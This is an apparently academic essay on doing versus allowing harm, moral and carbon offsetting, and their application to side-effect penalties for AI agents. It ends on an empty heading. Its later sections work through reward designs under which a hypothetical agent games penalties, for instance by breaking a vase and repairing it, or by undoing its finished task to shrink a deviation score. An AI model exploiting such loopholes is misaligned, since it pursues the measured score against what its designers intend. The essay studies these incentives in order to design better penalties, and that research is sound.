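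It doesn't follow that the poisoner is still doing harm at noon. *The Ethics of Continuing Harm* (Chapa, 2023) discusses a kidnapper in a C. S. Lewis novel who tells his prisoner that he is still kidnapping her. He is right, because he violates her freedom for as long as he holds her. The man with the teapot is in danger all morning, but he hasn't been harmed yet. He faces a continuing threat of a single harm, so the poisoning is a much less natural example of a continuing act than a kidnapping or Fagan's car on the constable's foot.

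The usual objection to this answer uses the case of the stranger on the road. If failing to warn two people amounts to killing them, the poisoner seems to face a choice between killing two and killing one. A defender can reply that people have more control over what they are doing now than over what they did earlier, so starting a new harm needs more justification than failing to stop an old one. Thomson similarly says that the question for someone about to act is what she may do here and now. Persson finds this special importance of the present mysterious.

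### Killing someone else to save the victim

Another reason to doubt the second claim is that even a person who is plainly killing several people is not always permitted to kill one instead.

Thomson imagines a surgeon who poisoned five patients because he stood to inherit from them. He now repents, but each patient needs an organ, and he can save them only by cutting up a healthy young man who has refused to be a donor. The surgeon will have murdered five people if he doesn't operate and killed one if he does. Thomson accepts that killing five is worse than killing one, but she denies that this settles whether he may operate. The young man has a right not to be cut up, and the surgeon can't override it to improve his own moral record.

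Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, considers an agent who is still in the middle of causing the deaths. A trolley's brakes have failed, and its driver is heading for five people. Philippa Foot, who invented the case, thought he could turn onto a side track and kill one person there, because he would be killing one instead of five. Kamm agrees, but thinks the driver may not stop the trolley by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path, or by setting off a bomb that also kills a bystander, even if he has no other way to avoid killing the five himself.

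If Kamm is right, the example of the stranger on the road does little to show whether failing to warn is a way of doing harm, because the poisoner might have no right to drive over the stranger whether or not it is.

But another of Kamm's cases is a problem for the view that doing harm explains the difference. A driver has stopped his trolley at a crossroads, where it will kill many people unless he sends it left, killing Jim, or right, killing Joe. Kamm thinks he might toss a coin to decide. If the trolley is already heading for Joe, though, she thinks the driver may not toss a coin to decide whether to turn it towards Jim instead. The number of deaths and the method of killing are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why the coin toss is allowed only in the first. The poisoner is in the position of the driver already heading for Joe, so she can't treat her victim's death and a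 stranger's as two killings she is free to choose between.

Kamm also describes a driver who has been thrown from his trolley and lands next to a switch. If he leaves the switch alone, he lets himself do harm. She thinks he may turn the trolley away from the five and towards the one, but that an ordinary bystander may do the same, and that neither may topple the man from the bridge. She is drawn to a general claim: the fact that someone will otherwise unjustly kill a larger number of people gives him no special permission to kill a smaller number. It may give him an obligation where a bystander has only an option. He must do what anyone may do to stop the trolley, and a bystander need not. (The person on the side track has no duty to cooperate, and Kamm thinks he may send the trolley back if he can.)

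Other philosophers allow people more freedom to limit their own wrongs. In a 2008 article, Thomson argued that the driver must turn the trolley but that a bystander may not. Kamm objects that this argument would let the driver kill the one person by any method, including making him fall from the bridge. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* goes further than Kamm would, arguing from consistency that a person has a duty to violate a few rights when this is the only way to stop herself from later violating more. That duty might apply to someone who knows she will poison a teapot tomorrow, but it isn't clear that it applies to someone who has already poisoned one, because she has no further violation to commit.

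Part of this disagreement is about whether the ban on killing is centred on the victim or the agent. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intricate Ethics* describes Kamm's defence of such restrictions as centred on the victim. The stranger on the road has the same claim not to be run over no matter who is driving or what she did that morning. This seems to better explain why the poisoner may not kill him.

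### Does the past add nothing?

A second answer to the puzzle accepts that the poisoner would merely be allowing harm. On this view, she can choose only what to do now, and she would now be failing to prevent a death. She therefore has no more reason to prevent it than a passer-by does, and she should go to the pond. Schünemann took much the same view of German law.

This answer easily explains why she may not drive over the stranger, since nobody may kill one person to save two. But it also requires her to let her own victim die.

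Unruh tests whether something other than the past could explain why that seems wrong. A failure to help can be worse because the victim is a friend, or because the agent promised to help, could help easily, or wants the victim to die. Unruh removes these differences. The victim is a stranger, the poisoner didn't intend to kill him, and someone pressured her into it. It still seems she should warn him first.

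Defenders of the second answer can say that this feeling is a mistake. Persson sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. A case from Unruh illustrates the worry. An agent has put white powder in a pot of tea and isn't sure whether it was arsenic or sugar. She can either pour the tea away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may let the five die even if she is only 75% certain that she used arsenic. If only one person would drink the tea, she would be giving up the certain rescue of five people for a 75% chance of saving one.

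That is a serious loss, and I would not want to defend it if her only aim were to avoid doing wrong herself. But she may be acting for her victim's sake. He can say that she put him in danger and must get him out of it, which the five strangers can't say. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer, 2023) similarly defends the ban on violating rights by appealing to the relation between an agent and her would-be victims.

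### An extra reason to help

Unruh's own answer rejects the third claim. The poisoner would be allowing harm, but there can be more reason to prevent one harm than another. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. If the poisoner fails to warn the man now, she allows him to come to harm.
2. Her earlier act is connected to the same harm as a doing, and her choice now decides whether that act becomes a killing.
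3. People are responsible for their own acts in a way that they aren't for other people's. By exposing the man to the poison she wronged him, and so she has a special obligation to him.
4. This obligation is stronger than the ordinary reason to help a stranger, but weaker than the reason against killing someone.

She must therefore warn her victim before going to the pond, but may not kill anyone on the way.

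Hanna had rejected the appeal to special obligations because of a different example. A man has a condition that will make him violent while he sleepwalks. The drug that would cure it is expensive, and the money would prevent far more harm if he gave it to charity. It seems he should still buy the drug, but he hasn't wronged anyone yet, so he has nothing to put right.

Unruh replies that people can also have special obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong. Someone who tends to drive when drunk should order a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. If it is odd to have an obligation to someone before wronging them, the sleepwalker may at least have an indirect duty to avoid incurring one.

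A simpler reply is that the ordinary duty not to harm people explains why the sleepwalker and the drinker should take precautions, whereas the poisoner is dealing with something she has already done. Restoring justice can still explain the teapot case, even though Hanna's example shows that it can't explain every case in which people should stop themselves from doing harm.

It is also hard to say what counts as one's own act. Persson imagines someone who feels a spasm beginning in a finger that rests on a trigger. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill a man. Persson doubts that it matters whether a twitch comes from inside or outside the body. One reply is that a spasm isn't something a person does. Another, which Fiona Woollard gives, is that people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do. The teapot case doesn't depend on this question, because the woman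 clearly poisoned the tea.

The agent can also be an institution, if it lasts long enough to be responsible for what it did earlier. Unruh's example is a city council that bought cheap switchboards for its railway and years later refuses to replace the faulty ones. The council lets itself do harm, while a campaign group that could have pressed for new switchboards, but had no part in buying the old ones, merely allows it. Unruh argues that a government which paid for coal-fired power stations would likewise let itself do harm if, 50 years later, it failed to limit the resulting climate change.

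One could instead reject the first claim and put letting oneself do harm in a category between doing and allowing harm. Unruh jokingly calls this "dallowing" and objects that we can't learn from the label how much worse it is than allowing harm. That is fair, but the same objection applies to Unruh's extra reason. It outweighs saving two drowning strangers and perhaps five, but we can't work out from the argument whether it would outweigh saving a hundred.

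### Ross and the duty of reparation

W. D. Ross had already given a reason to help one's own victims first that doesn't rely on the difference between doing and allowing. His list of basic duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930) includes reparation for one's own earlier wrongful acts, along with keeping promises, returning favours, helping others and not injuring them. He called these duties "prima facie", meaning that each always counts for something but another may outweigh it.

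Someone who thinks killing is no worse than letting die can still accept a duty of reparation. Ross thought no general rule could rank the duties, but he considered the duties to repair one's wrongs, keep promises and return favours especially stringent. He also thought the duty not to injure people was generally more stringent than the duty to help them. These views give the usual verdicts about the pond and the road.

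One might object that repair comes after damage, and at noon the man is still healthy. But it would be strange if the poisoner had to compensate his widow in the evening and had no special duty to telephone him in the afternoon. She has also wronged him already by putting his life at risk. (Whether she could make up for it with some separate good deed is another matter.)

The more serious limitation is that Ross bases the duty on a wrongful act, so his account fits the poisoner much better than the careful driver who hits a pedestrian.

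### Two buttons

Hanna's second set of cases concerns people who have started more than one threat. Last week, an agent set off something that is now about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button, starting a reaction that will save the five but kill one other person. She can now press a second button to stop the reaction. If she does, the one will live and the five will die.

Suppose it was wrong to press the first button, as it would be wrong to drive over the stranger on the road. Hanna thinks deontologists would have to say that the agent who pressed it must press the second. It would be very odd to forbid her to start the reaction but let her leave it running when she could easily stop it. So she must end the threat she started more recently, although the older one will kill five times as many people.

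None of the answers to the teapot case clearly supports this verdict. Whatever she chooses, she lets herself do harm. An extra reason to protect one's own victims applies to all six people, and if it is equally strong for each, she has more reason to leave the reaction alone, because fewer people would be harmed. The special importance of the present doesn't support the verdict either, since she started both threats in the past.

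Hanna suggests that people give more weight to the harmful act closer to the present. Unruh tests this by moving the decision to a time before either act. The agent knows that she will start the threat to the five and later press the first button, which she can disable now. Starting the threat to the five is then the nearer act, so if nearness mattered, she should leave the button working to save them. Yet disabling it still seems permissible. Unruh concludes that the order of the acts matters, not their nearness. People object more to starting a new threat than to leaving an earlier one to run.

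Unruh also questions whether the agent must press the second button. Once she has pressed the first, the five are arguably out of danger, and she may not endanger them again. Pressing the second button would then be like the stranger putting the man back on the railway track. But that man was already clear of the rails, while in Hanna's case the reaction is still running and hasn't yet saved anyone, so stopping it is more like giving up a rescue halfway. I think Hanna is right about the second button, because the agent should give up a rescue that works by killing someone.

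Unruh adds a third button, which the agent could press in advance to disable the second. If she ought to reverse a wrong choice when she can, she ought not to press the third button, because doing so would make the choice irreversible. But if reversing the choice would itself be wrong, she may press the third button to remove the temptation to reverse it.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by how good their results are, think the puzzle comes from the doctrine of doing and allowing. In the teapot case, they argue that the reason to help someone is the good that helping would do. Nothing the poisoner does this afternoon can change what she did this morning. Her victim's death would be no worse than the death of someone in the pond, so she should save two people instead of one. As Unruh notes, utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist view, also implies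 that she should drive over the stranger if that will save two others.

The consequentialist can explain why people usually expect whoever made a danger to deal with it. That person is often the first to know about it, and may be the only one who knows what the poison was. People who expect to repair the dangers they create are also likely to be more careful. These are good reasons for a general practice, and they cover most real cases, including Miller's. But they don't apply when the person who made the danger can do more good elsewhere and nobody will find out.

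Consequentialists can also point out that deontologists have trouble distinguishing doing from allowing. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* gives an example in which a financial adviser wrongly believes that his client wants to donate enough money to save a life, and the client calls to stop him. If that call counts as killing, people should be careful about setting up automatic donations, because cancelling one would be far more serious than never starting one.

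Ross objected that this approach treats other people only as possible beneficiaries, when they are also people we have made promises to or wronged. The poisoner's victim has a complaint against her in particular, which a theory that counts only future harms and benefits can't explain. A consequentialist may accept being unable to explain it in return for saving an extra life. But the same theory implies that the surgeon should cut up the young man, and that seems to me too much to accept.

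### What the maker must give up, and whether innocence matters

The various views differ more about how much a person must sacrifice to help than about whether she should help. Everyone agrees that the poisoner should warn her victim if it takes only a phone call, but they disagree about whether she must do so if it means losing a fortune or a limb.

| View | How much must the maker of the danger bear? | Does it matter if she was innocent? |
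|---|---|---|
| Letting oneself do harm counts as doing harm | As much as she would have to bear to avoid killing someone | No, if she caused the danger |
| It is mere allowing | As much as any passer-by | No, because the past adds nothing |
| It is allowing, with an extra reason to help (Unruh) | More than a passer-by, but less than to avoid killing | It may weaken the extra reason |
| Reparation (Ross) | Often a great deal, depending on the other duties involved | Yes, because the duty rests on a wrongful act |
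| Consequentialism | Any cost smaller than the good she would do | No |

Under consequentialism, a person who endangers someone may have to give up nearly everything to save him, but so would a stranger who could save him by making the same sacrifice.

Most deontologists think a bystander need not die to save others. In her 2008 article, however, Thomson held that a trolley driver must steer the trolley so that it kills only himself, if he can, because he would otherwise kill five people. This is very demanding, particularly since his brakes failed through no fault of his own. It also applies most directly to someone who is still driving. A person whose act is over lets harm happen, and on Unruh's account she need not bear quite as much.

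Woollard suggests that the person who made a danger should bear more than a bystander because she is part of the threat. Requiring her to help is less of an imposition than requiring help from someone who has nothing to do with the danger. Kamm adds that the person who made the danger may sometimes impose burdens on those close to her. For example, she might be allowed to spend so much on saving her potential victims that her family suffers serious hardship, while a bystander might not be.

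In another version of Unruh's teapot case, the agent innocently puts arsenic in the tea because one of the people who will drink it had mislabelled a jar. Once she finds out, it still seems that she should go back and save the tea drinkers rather than other strangers. Unruh allows that the agent's obligation might be weaker than a guilty poisoner's, but prefers to say that she should take responsibility for what she did. Unruh models this on Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution and rightly doesn't regard the accident as he would if someone else had been driving.

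I think Unruh is right about the jar, but this case needs a different explanation. An agent who reasonably trusted a label may not have wronged anyone. If she hasn't, her special reason to help has to come simply from having caused the danger. Ross gives some support for this in his discussion of promises, where a justified act can still leave a duty to make amends. He thought it right to break a trivial promise to help the victims of an accident, but he also thought that the person who broke it must make it up to the person he let down.

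Innocence seems more relevant to how much the agent must sacrifice. It is harsher to demand her savings from someone who trusted a wrong label than from someone who created the danger in order to inherit. Kamm similarly doubts that the trolley driver treats the five unjustly by refusing to kill someone else deliberately, if their deaths would be due largely to factors beyond his control. But the woman with the mislabelled jar must still make a telephone call, even if she has to leave somebody else's emergency to do so.

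## Does an equal good cancel a harm?

Ross thought people should make amends for their wrongs, but that leaves open what counts as amends. Suppose a visitor knocks a vase off a shelf. If she catches it, she prevents the harm. If it breaks and she glues it back together, she repairs the damage, though the owner goes without it until the glue dries. If she instead pays him what the vase was worth, she compensates him, but he has money rather than a vase.

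A passenger who takes a flight can respond to her carbon emissions in another way, by paying someone to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Unlike the visitor, who caught the vase itself, she doesn't capture the gas that came out of the engines. This is moral offsetting, which here means adding to a harm and reducing the same harm by at least as much through a separate act.

Other writers use the phrase more broadly. *Can we offset immorality?* (2016) gives the example of buying someone dinner after breaking a promise to come to their game. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine that Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. He can catch it, let it break a bone and pay her hospital bills, or let it break a bone and give the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which does nothing for Gemma. In their harsher example,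 Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire-safety work that saves at least as many lives elsewhere. Hardly anyone would say that the payment makes the arson acceptable. The dispute about carbon offsets is largely over whether the passenger's payment is more like catching the brick or Marvin's donation.

### Broome and MacAskill on carbon offsets

The philosopher John Broome defended carbon offsets in his 2012 book *Climate Matters*. As *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* explains, he separates duties of justice, which forbid harming people even for a good cause, from duties to improve the world. His main argument, quoted in *Carbon Offsetting* (Baras 2022), is that warming depends on how much greenhouse gas is in the air, not on which molecules make up the total. Someone who removes as much as she emits therefore adds nothing on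 balance, so she does no harm and no injustice. Broome accepts that the same money would do more good treating tuberculosis, so his case for offsetting depends on the duty not to harm.

William MacAskill made a similar claim in *Doing Good Better* (2015). He contrasted carbon offsets with buying an indulgence for adultery, and said that an effective offset prevents the emissions from ever harming anyone. The blog post *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) takes the same side and compares the passenger with someone who fixes a car's faulty brakes before driving it. Fixing the brakes makes the driving harmless, rather than outweighing its harm with a good deed.

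The comparison has a weak point, because the mechanic works on the car that would have hurt someone, while the passenger's payment leaves the gas from her flight in the air.

### The zapping machine

In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) agrees that moral offsetting can be permissible but denies that it prevents harm.

In his main example, an evil person, B, has built a machine that will soon give an innocent person, C, a mildly painful zap. The more weight on the machine's scale, the more the zap will hurt. The scale now holds 7 pounds. A bystander, A, may take a weight off only by adding one or by paying a large fee.

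| Case | What A does | Result for C | Deigan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap Non-Interference | Nothing | A 7-pound zap | Permissible |
| Zap Increase | Dumps an unwanted 1-pound weight on the scale | An 8-pound zap | Wrong |
| Zap Offsetting (Negative) | Adds a 1-pound weight and takes a 2-pound one | A 6-pound zap | Permissible |
| Zap Offsetting | Adds a red 1-pound weight and takes a blue one, preferring the colour | A 7-pound zap | Permissible |
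| Zap Replacement | Stops B's zap, then gives C a zap of the same voltage | The same zap, from A | Wrong |

On Broome and MacAskill's account, Zap Offsetting is permissible because removing the blue weight stops the red one from doing harm. Deigan replies that it does not, since the red weight is still on the scale when the zap comes, pressing down as hard as it would have with the blue one there. If I unload my own gun before pulling the trigger, I stop myself from shooting anyone, but if I unload somebody else's, my own shot is as dangerous as before, even though I may save a life. Broome himself wrote that the molecules a person emits "will wreak their damage" even after she has offset them.

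Deigan also considers a version in which A removes the blue weight first, lowering the scale to 6 pounds, and then adds the red one. If the scale had held 6 pounds from the start, adding a red one-pound weight would plainly make the zap worse. Everything from the placing of the weight to C's pain is the same in both cases, so Deigan concludes that A's adding the red weight makes the zap worse too.

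One reply is that if A was never going to pay the fee to take a weight away, C would have felt the same pain without the exchange. That seems correct, and it may be all Broome needed. But it defends only the exchange as a whole, and making this reply means giving up the claim that the offset makes the emission harmless.

If adding the red weight does harm, a rule against doing harm needs an exception for it, and Deigan finds that none of the usual exceptions fits. People may sometimes do harm to achieve a much greater good, but A gains only a weight in a nicer colour. The exception for harm that benefits the victim doesn't fit either, because C gains nothing. A doctor may not cut off a patient's right leg without permission in order to save the left one, even though the patient would end up with one leg either way.

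### A limit on net contributions

Deigan therefore replaces the rule against doing harm. In each of the permissible cases he starts from, a harmful event is coming whatever the agent does, and how bad it will be depends on some quantity, such as the weight on a scale or the poison in a well. Before the event, the agent adds to the quantity and also removes at least as much.

Deigan requires that an agent's behaviour, taken as a whole, make no positive net contribution to a harm. A simpler version of the new rule would forbid increasing a harm without offsetting the increase, but it would allow double counting. Someone could add two 1-pound weights, remove one, and count that removal as the offset for each addition.

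Deigan then refines this to cover each aspect of a harm separately. Suppose one scale sets the voltage of the zap and another sets how long it lasts. He thinks A may not move weights from the first to the second without C's consent, even if a longer, weaker zap would be no worse overall. So the final version forbids a positive net contribution to any aspect of a harm.

This rule still forbids ordinary violence. Someone who punches a stranger contributes all of the harm, and can reduce that contribution to zero only by not landing the punch. The rule also forbids Zap Replacement. Once A has stopped B's zap, no harm is coming to C, so A contributes all of the harm from the zap that follows.

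This distinction separates several cases that are difficult for side-effect penalties. An agent that opens a door and closes it before the wind reaches the vase makes no net contribution to harm, and neither does a car that sets off towards a red light and then brakes for the pedestrian. An agent that takes a vase off a conveyor belt and puts it back commits a Zap Replacement, because it prevents one breakage and then causes another. So does a stranger who lifts a man off a railway track and then lays him back on it.

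However, Deigan can't fully explain why the distinction matters. Many deontologists derive the rule against harming from people's right to control their own bodies. But A's zap feels exactly like B's, and it is hard to see why exchanging one for the other imposes on C when exchanging the weights does not. Deigan also leaves open the exact meaning of "impending" harm. A programmer would need at least that definition, because the rule's verdict depends on whether the returned vase suffers the original breakage or a new one.

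### Poisoned water and shifting storms

Philosophers have said little about Deigan's constraint directly, but some arguments in the wider debate about carbon bear on it. In one of Deigan's cases, a well contains 100 milligrams of poison. A earns $1,000 for adding 10 more and pays $950 for an enzyme, added with the poison, that neutralizes at least 10. Deigan thinks this is permissible. Baras describes a similar case in which many people are secretly putting toxin into drinking water. Baras thinks it is significantly better never to add any than to add some and extract the same amount, because adding it makes a person part of a harmful scheme.

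These judgements are compatible, since an act can be permissible without being the best choice. But Baras's case counts against treating "add and extract" as morally the same as "never add", as a measure of the total does.

Baras also doubts that real offsets bring the total back to where it was. Trees return most of their carbon to the air within about a hundred years, while fossil fuel would have stayed underground for many millions of years. Protecting one forest may send the loggers to another. In principle, a buyer can make up for these shortfalls by buying more offsets.

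Buying more carbon offsets doesn't answer the objection that John and colleagues raise. Weather is chaotic, so adding greenhouse gas over the Atlantic in May and removing it over the Congo in June changes where storms strike decades later. Some people who would have been safe suffer, and others escape harm. If each storm is a separate harm, the passenger makes a positive net contribution to some of them, so offsetting fails Deigan's test as well as Broome's.

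*Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) accepts that offsets move harm from one person to another but denies that this is unjust. In Elson's example, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057 if he stays at home, and one hits Jessica in 2027 if he flies and offsets. Nobody can know this in advance, so his choice raises nobody's risk. He also can't avoid moving storms, because even going to the supermarket tonight instead of tomorrow moves them. Elson reports that Broome has given up his 2012 view for one closer to Elson's. *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023) similarly distinguishes changing who suffers from worsening anyone's prospects, and uses the example of shaking a bag before someone draws the loser's name.

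John and colleagues reply with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Each civilian's risk returns to its original level, but she has plainly done wrong, so equal risk isn't always enough. It is less clear that the example shows the passenger does wrong, because the mercenary could have avoided endangering anyone by not firing, while every way of living affects the weather.

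Elson concedes more about timing. A plane emits its gas next week and a tree absorbs it over a century, so people alive in the near future bear extra risk for the benefit of those who come later. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), a reply to Elson, argues this point further and adds that not emitting is a defensible default.

### What the final state leaves out

A penalty that compares only final states can't apply Deigan's constraint, because the final state doesn't record who caused what. The table is based on the assumptions that each pound on the scale counts as one unit of pain, that the replacement zap counts as the same seven units, and that A adds the red weight one step before taking the blue one.

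| What the penalty measures | Zap Offsetting | Zap Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, compared with a world in which A did nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline with rollout, counting only increases in pain | 1 | 7 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline with rollout, counting increases and decreases | 2 | 14 |
| A's net contribution to the harm | 0 | 7 |

The stepwise baseline separates the two cases, but it also penalizes the harmless exchange. That penalty would disappear if A swapped both weights in a single step, although C would have no reason to care how many steps the swap took.

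The same difficulty arises for philosophers who define harm by comparison with inaction. Immerman argues in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that harming people means making them worse off than they would have been if you had left them alone. By this test, everything A does in Zap Replacement, taken together, is harmless. The zap is harmful if we judge it alone, but then the red weight seems to be harmful as well.

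Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity add another baseline for a related case. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* describes their example. A boat trip releases 100 units of toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. Ned is about to take such a trip. A pays him to cancel and goes boating instead, so the river is no dirtier than if A had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity think A acts wrongly, and they compare the result with a river that neither man has polluted. A similar baseline for the conveyor belt would leave out the breakage the agent prevented and penalize the agent for putting the vase back.

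Berkey objects that this gives no credit for stopping someone else. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units. A can spend $100 to extract 100 units while Ned goes boating too, which leaves 1,100. Or A can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend $50 to extract 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's baseline allows the first plan and forbids the second, although the second is better for everyone downstream. An AI agent with such a baseline might likewise reject the safer of two plans.

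Comparing final states can also miss the difference between an original and a copy. SafeLife is a set of test worlds in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) scores side effects by comparing where cells of each type end up with where they would have been without the agent. If the agent wipes out a pattern and builds an identical one in the same place, the score can be zero. That seems right for a mass-produced vase, but a perfect copy of a grandmother's vase is closer to compensation than to repair, and the owner might well refuse it. A designer can distinguish the copy from the original by recording an object's history as part of the state. The colours in SafeLife can do this, since they can show which cells the agent made.

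Adding values together also loses information. Suppose a penalty is based on two possible future tasks, putting flowers in the vase and fetching a box from a locked attic. If the agent does nothing, only the first is possible, so their values are 1 and 0. If the agent breaks the vase and unlocks the attic, the values are 0 and 1. The total is 1 either way, so a reward for the total is the same in both cases, as if unlocking the attic fully made up for breaking the vase.

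Krakovna and colleagues avoid this trade in their work on future tasks by capping each value at its baseline level before adding:

capped total = the sum, over all tasks i, of min(Vᵢ(present state), Vᵢ(baseline state))

Doing nothing now scores 1. Breaking the vase and unlocking the attic scores min(0, 1) + min(1, 0) = 0, so the gain no longer cancels the loss. Relative reachability has the same effect because it counts the loss for each state separately. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that replaced the sushi on a belt with a vase might have as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment might not count the loss of the sushi.

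The cap works much like Deigan's rule about aspects, which forbids offsetting a zap's longer duration by making it weaker. But the cap protects the agent's options, which C's pain might not affect.

### Breaking things that are cheap to repair

Even a penalty that can be removed only by restoring the damaged object can encourage damage if it measures only the final state. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 reward per step. Walking through a vase breaks it but saves six steps, and the robot can then restore the vase perfectly in two. If the robot doesn't restore the vase, it stays broken for ten steps. The table shows what the robot gains or loses compared with walking around the vase.

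| When the penalty applies | Break it and leave it | Break it and repair it |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, 1 if the vase is broken | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| At the moment of damage, 1 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 |
| At every step while the vase is broken, 0.1 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| At the moment of damage, 1, with 0.5 back for repair | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.1 |

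When the penalty is applied at the end, the robot breaks the vase every time and then repairs it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 makes no difference, because the robot never incurs it. If one repair in ten fails, the expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, so breaking the vase stops being worthwhile once the full penalty exceeds 4. The robot therefore has the strongest incentive to break the vase when repair is most reliable.

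A penalty at the moment of damage stops the robot from breaking the vase on purpose. But if it breaks one by accident, repairing it subtracts another 0.2 from its reward and adds nothing, so the robot leaves the pieces on the floor. The stepwise baseline has the same fault in the open-door example.

Penalizing the robot for every step that the vase is broken gives it a reason to repair the vase quickly. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the robot still does better by breaking the vase first, but above 0.2 per step it doesn't. This kind of penalty also suits harms that continue until somebody acts. Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that our past emissions are still doing harm because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, and that justice requires us to offset them too.

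However, charging at every step works only if the deviation measure registers damage that the robot could repair, which undiscounted relative reachability doesn't.

Returning part of the penalty when the robot repairs the damage deals with both problems in the example. The robot walks around the vase, and after an accident it repairs the vase because it loses 0.2 by doing so and gets 0.5 back. The returned part has to exceed what the robot loses by making the repair, and the rest of the penalty has to exceed what it gains by breaking and repairing the vase. The designer therefore needs rough estimates of that loss and that gain.

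A full refund brings back the original problem. SafeLife's task reward works this way. At each step the agent receives V(new state) − V(old state), where V is the board's value in points. The agent loses 3 points if it destroys a cell it was supposed to build, and gets 3 back for restoring it. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, leaving V(final state) − V(starting state). Apart from any discounting, then, a penalty with a full refund is the same as a penalty at the end.

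The timing of the evaluation matters as well as the timing of the penalty. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that SafeLife can supply a penalty at every step during training but computes its overall side-effect score after the episode ends. That score would be the same whether an agent had left a pattern alone or had destroyed and rebuilt it.

Governments face a version of this incentive. *Overshoot and Recover* describes how climate models already rely heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air later, although only a few such projects exist. A plan that counts only the final concentration leaves out the harm people suffer before the removal and depends on a repair that nobody has yet carried out on that scale.

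One possible response is to set a minimum price for repair. Berkey proposes something similar for the river case, where A must spend at least what it would cost to extract the toxin, even if paying Ned to stay home is cheaper. But his reason is that A shouldn't profit from Ned's wrongful plans. If extraction were cheap, his rule would let A go boating for very little.

It is sometimes acceptable to break something on the grounds that it can easily be repaired. A plumber cuts into a wall to reach a leaking pipe and plasters over the hole afterwards, and the owner would be annoyed if he refused. A heavy penalty at the moment of damage would discourage him from doing this. A penalty applied only at the end would allow it, but would also allow him to cut through the wall to avoid walking to the door, provided he repaired it afterwards.

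## Can the task reward stop an agent from undoing its task?

Under Krakovna's criterion for offsetting, undoing an effect is undesirable if the effect is part of the agent's objective, and desirable if it isn't. An agent should therefore leave a rescued vase off the conveyor belt, and close a door that it opened only to get out. Similarly, a plumber who has mended a pipe should plaster over the hole he cut in the wall to reach it, but he shouldn't bring back the leak, because the owner wanted a sound pipe.

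She had come close to this criterion earlier. Her slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, list "no offsetting incentive" as a desirable property, meaning that the agent has no reason to undo the effects of achieving its objective. Closing the door was compatible with that definition, but the stepwise baseline removed the reason to undo anything.

The agent still needs a way to know which effects belong to its objective. Krakovna, writing as Vika, calls these task effects and relies on the task reward to identify them. Her remedy keeps the initial inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to undo everything, and rewards the agent for every step in which the task remains done. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at each step while the vase is whole, instead of a single reward when the vase leaves the belt. Krakovna and colleagues think it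 is reasonable to ask this of a designer, because saying which effects make up the task is part of saying what the agent should do, whereas nobody can list everything it should avoid.

### How heavy the penalty can be

Suppose an agent has finished its task but left a door open, and has ten steps left. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the task stays finished. The finished task also counts as a deviation of 1, because the task would be unfinished if the agent had done nothing. The open door counts as a deviation of 0.1. Closing the door subtracts 0.2 from the reward once, and the act of undoing the task subtracts nothing.

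The agent gets 1 − λ per step if it leaves the task done and 0 if it undoes it, so it leaves the task done if λ is below 1. The open door adds a penalty of 0.1λ per step, or λ over the ten steps, so closing it is worthwhile if λ is above 0.2. The agent therefore leaves the task done and closes the door only when λ is between 0.2 and 1.

With a one-off reward of 10, there is no such range, because the agent does better by undoing the task at every λ above zero, as it did with the vase on the belt. Even if undoing the task reduced the agent's reward by 0.2, the agent would leave the task done only when λ was below 0.02, and it would then leave the door open.

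| What the agent does next | 1 per step, λ = 0.1 | 1 per step, λ = 0.5 | 1 per step, λ = 1.5 | One-off 10, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task, leaves the door open | **8.9** | 4.5 | −6.5 | 4.5 |
| Keeps the task, closes the door | 8.8 | **4.8** | −5.2 | 4.8 |
| Undoes the task, leaves the door open | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 9.5 |
| Undoes the task, closes the door | −0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.2** | **9.8** |

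More generally, let r be the reward per step, D the deviation of the finished task, e the deviation of the open door, c the cost of closing it, and n the number of steps left. The agent behaves well when

c / (n × e) < λ < r / D

With only two steps left, the lower limit rises to 1 and the range disappears, so an agent that finishes late leaves the door open. A designer can widen the range by increasing the reward for the finished task. With a reward of 5 per step, the range runs from 0.2 to 5.

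### What a steady reward encourages

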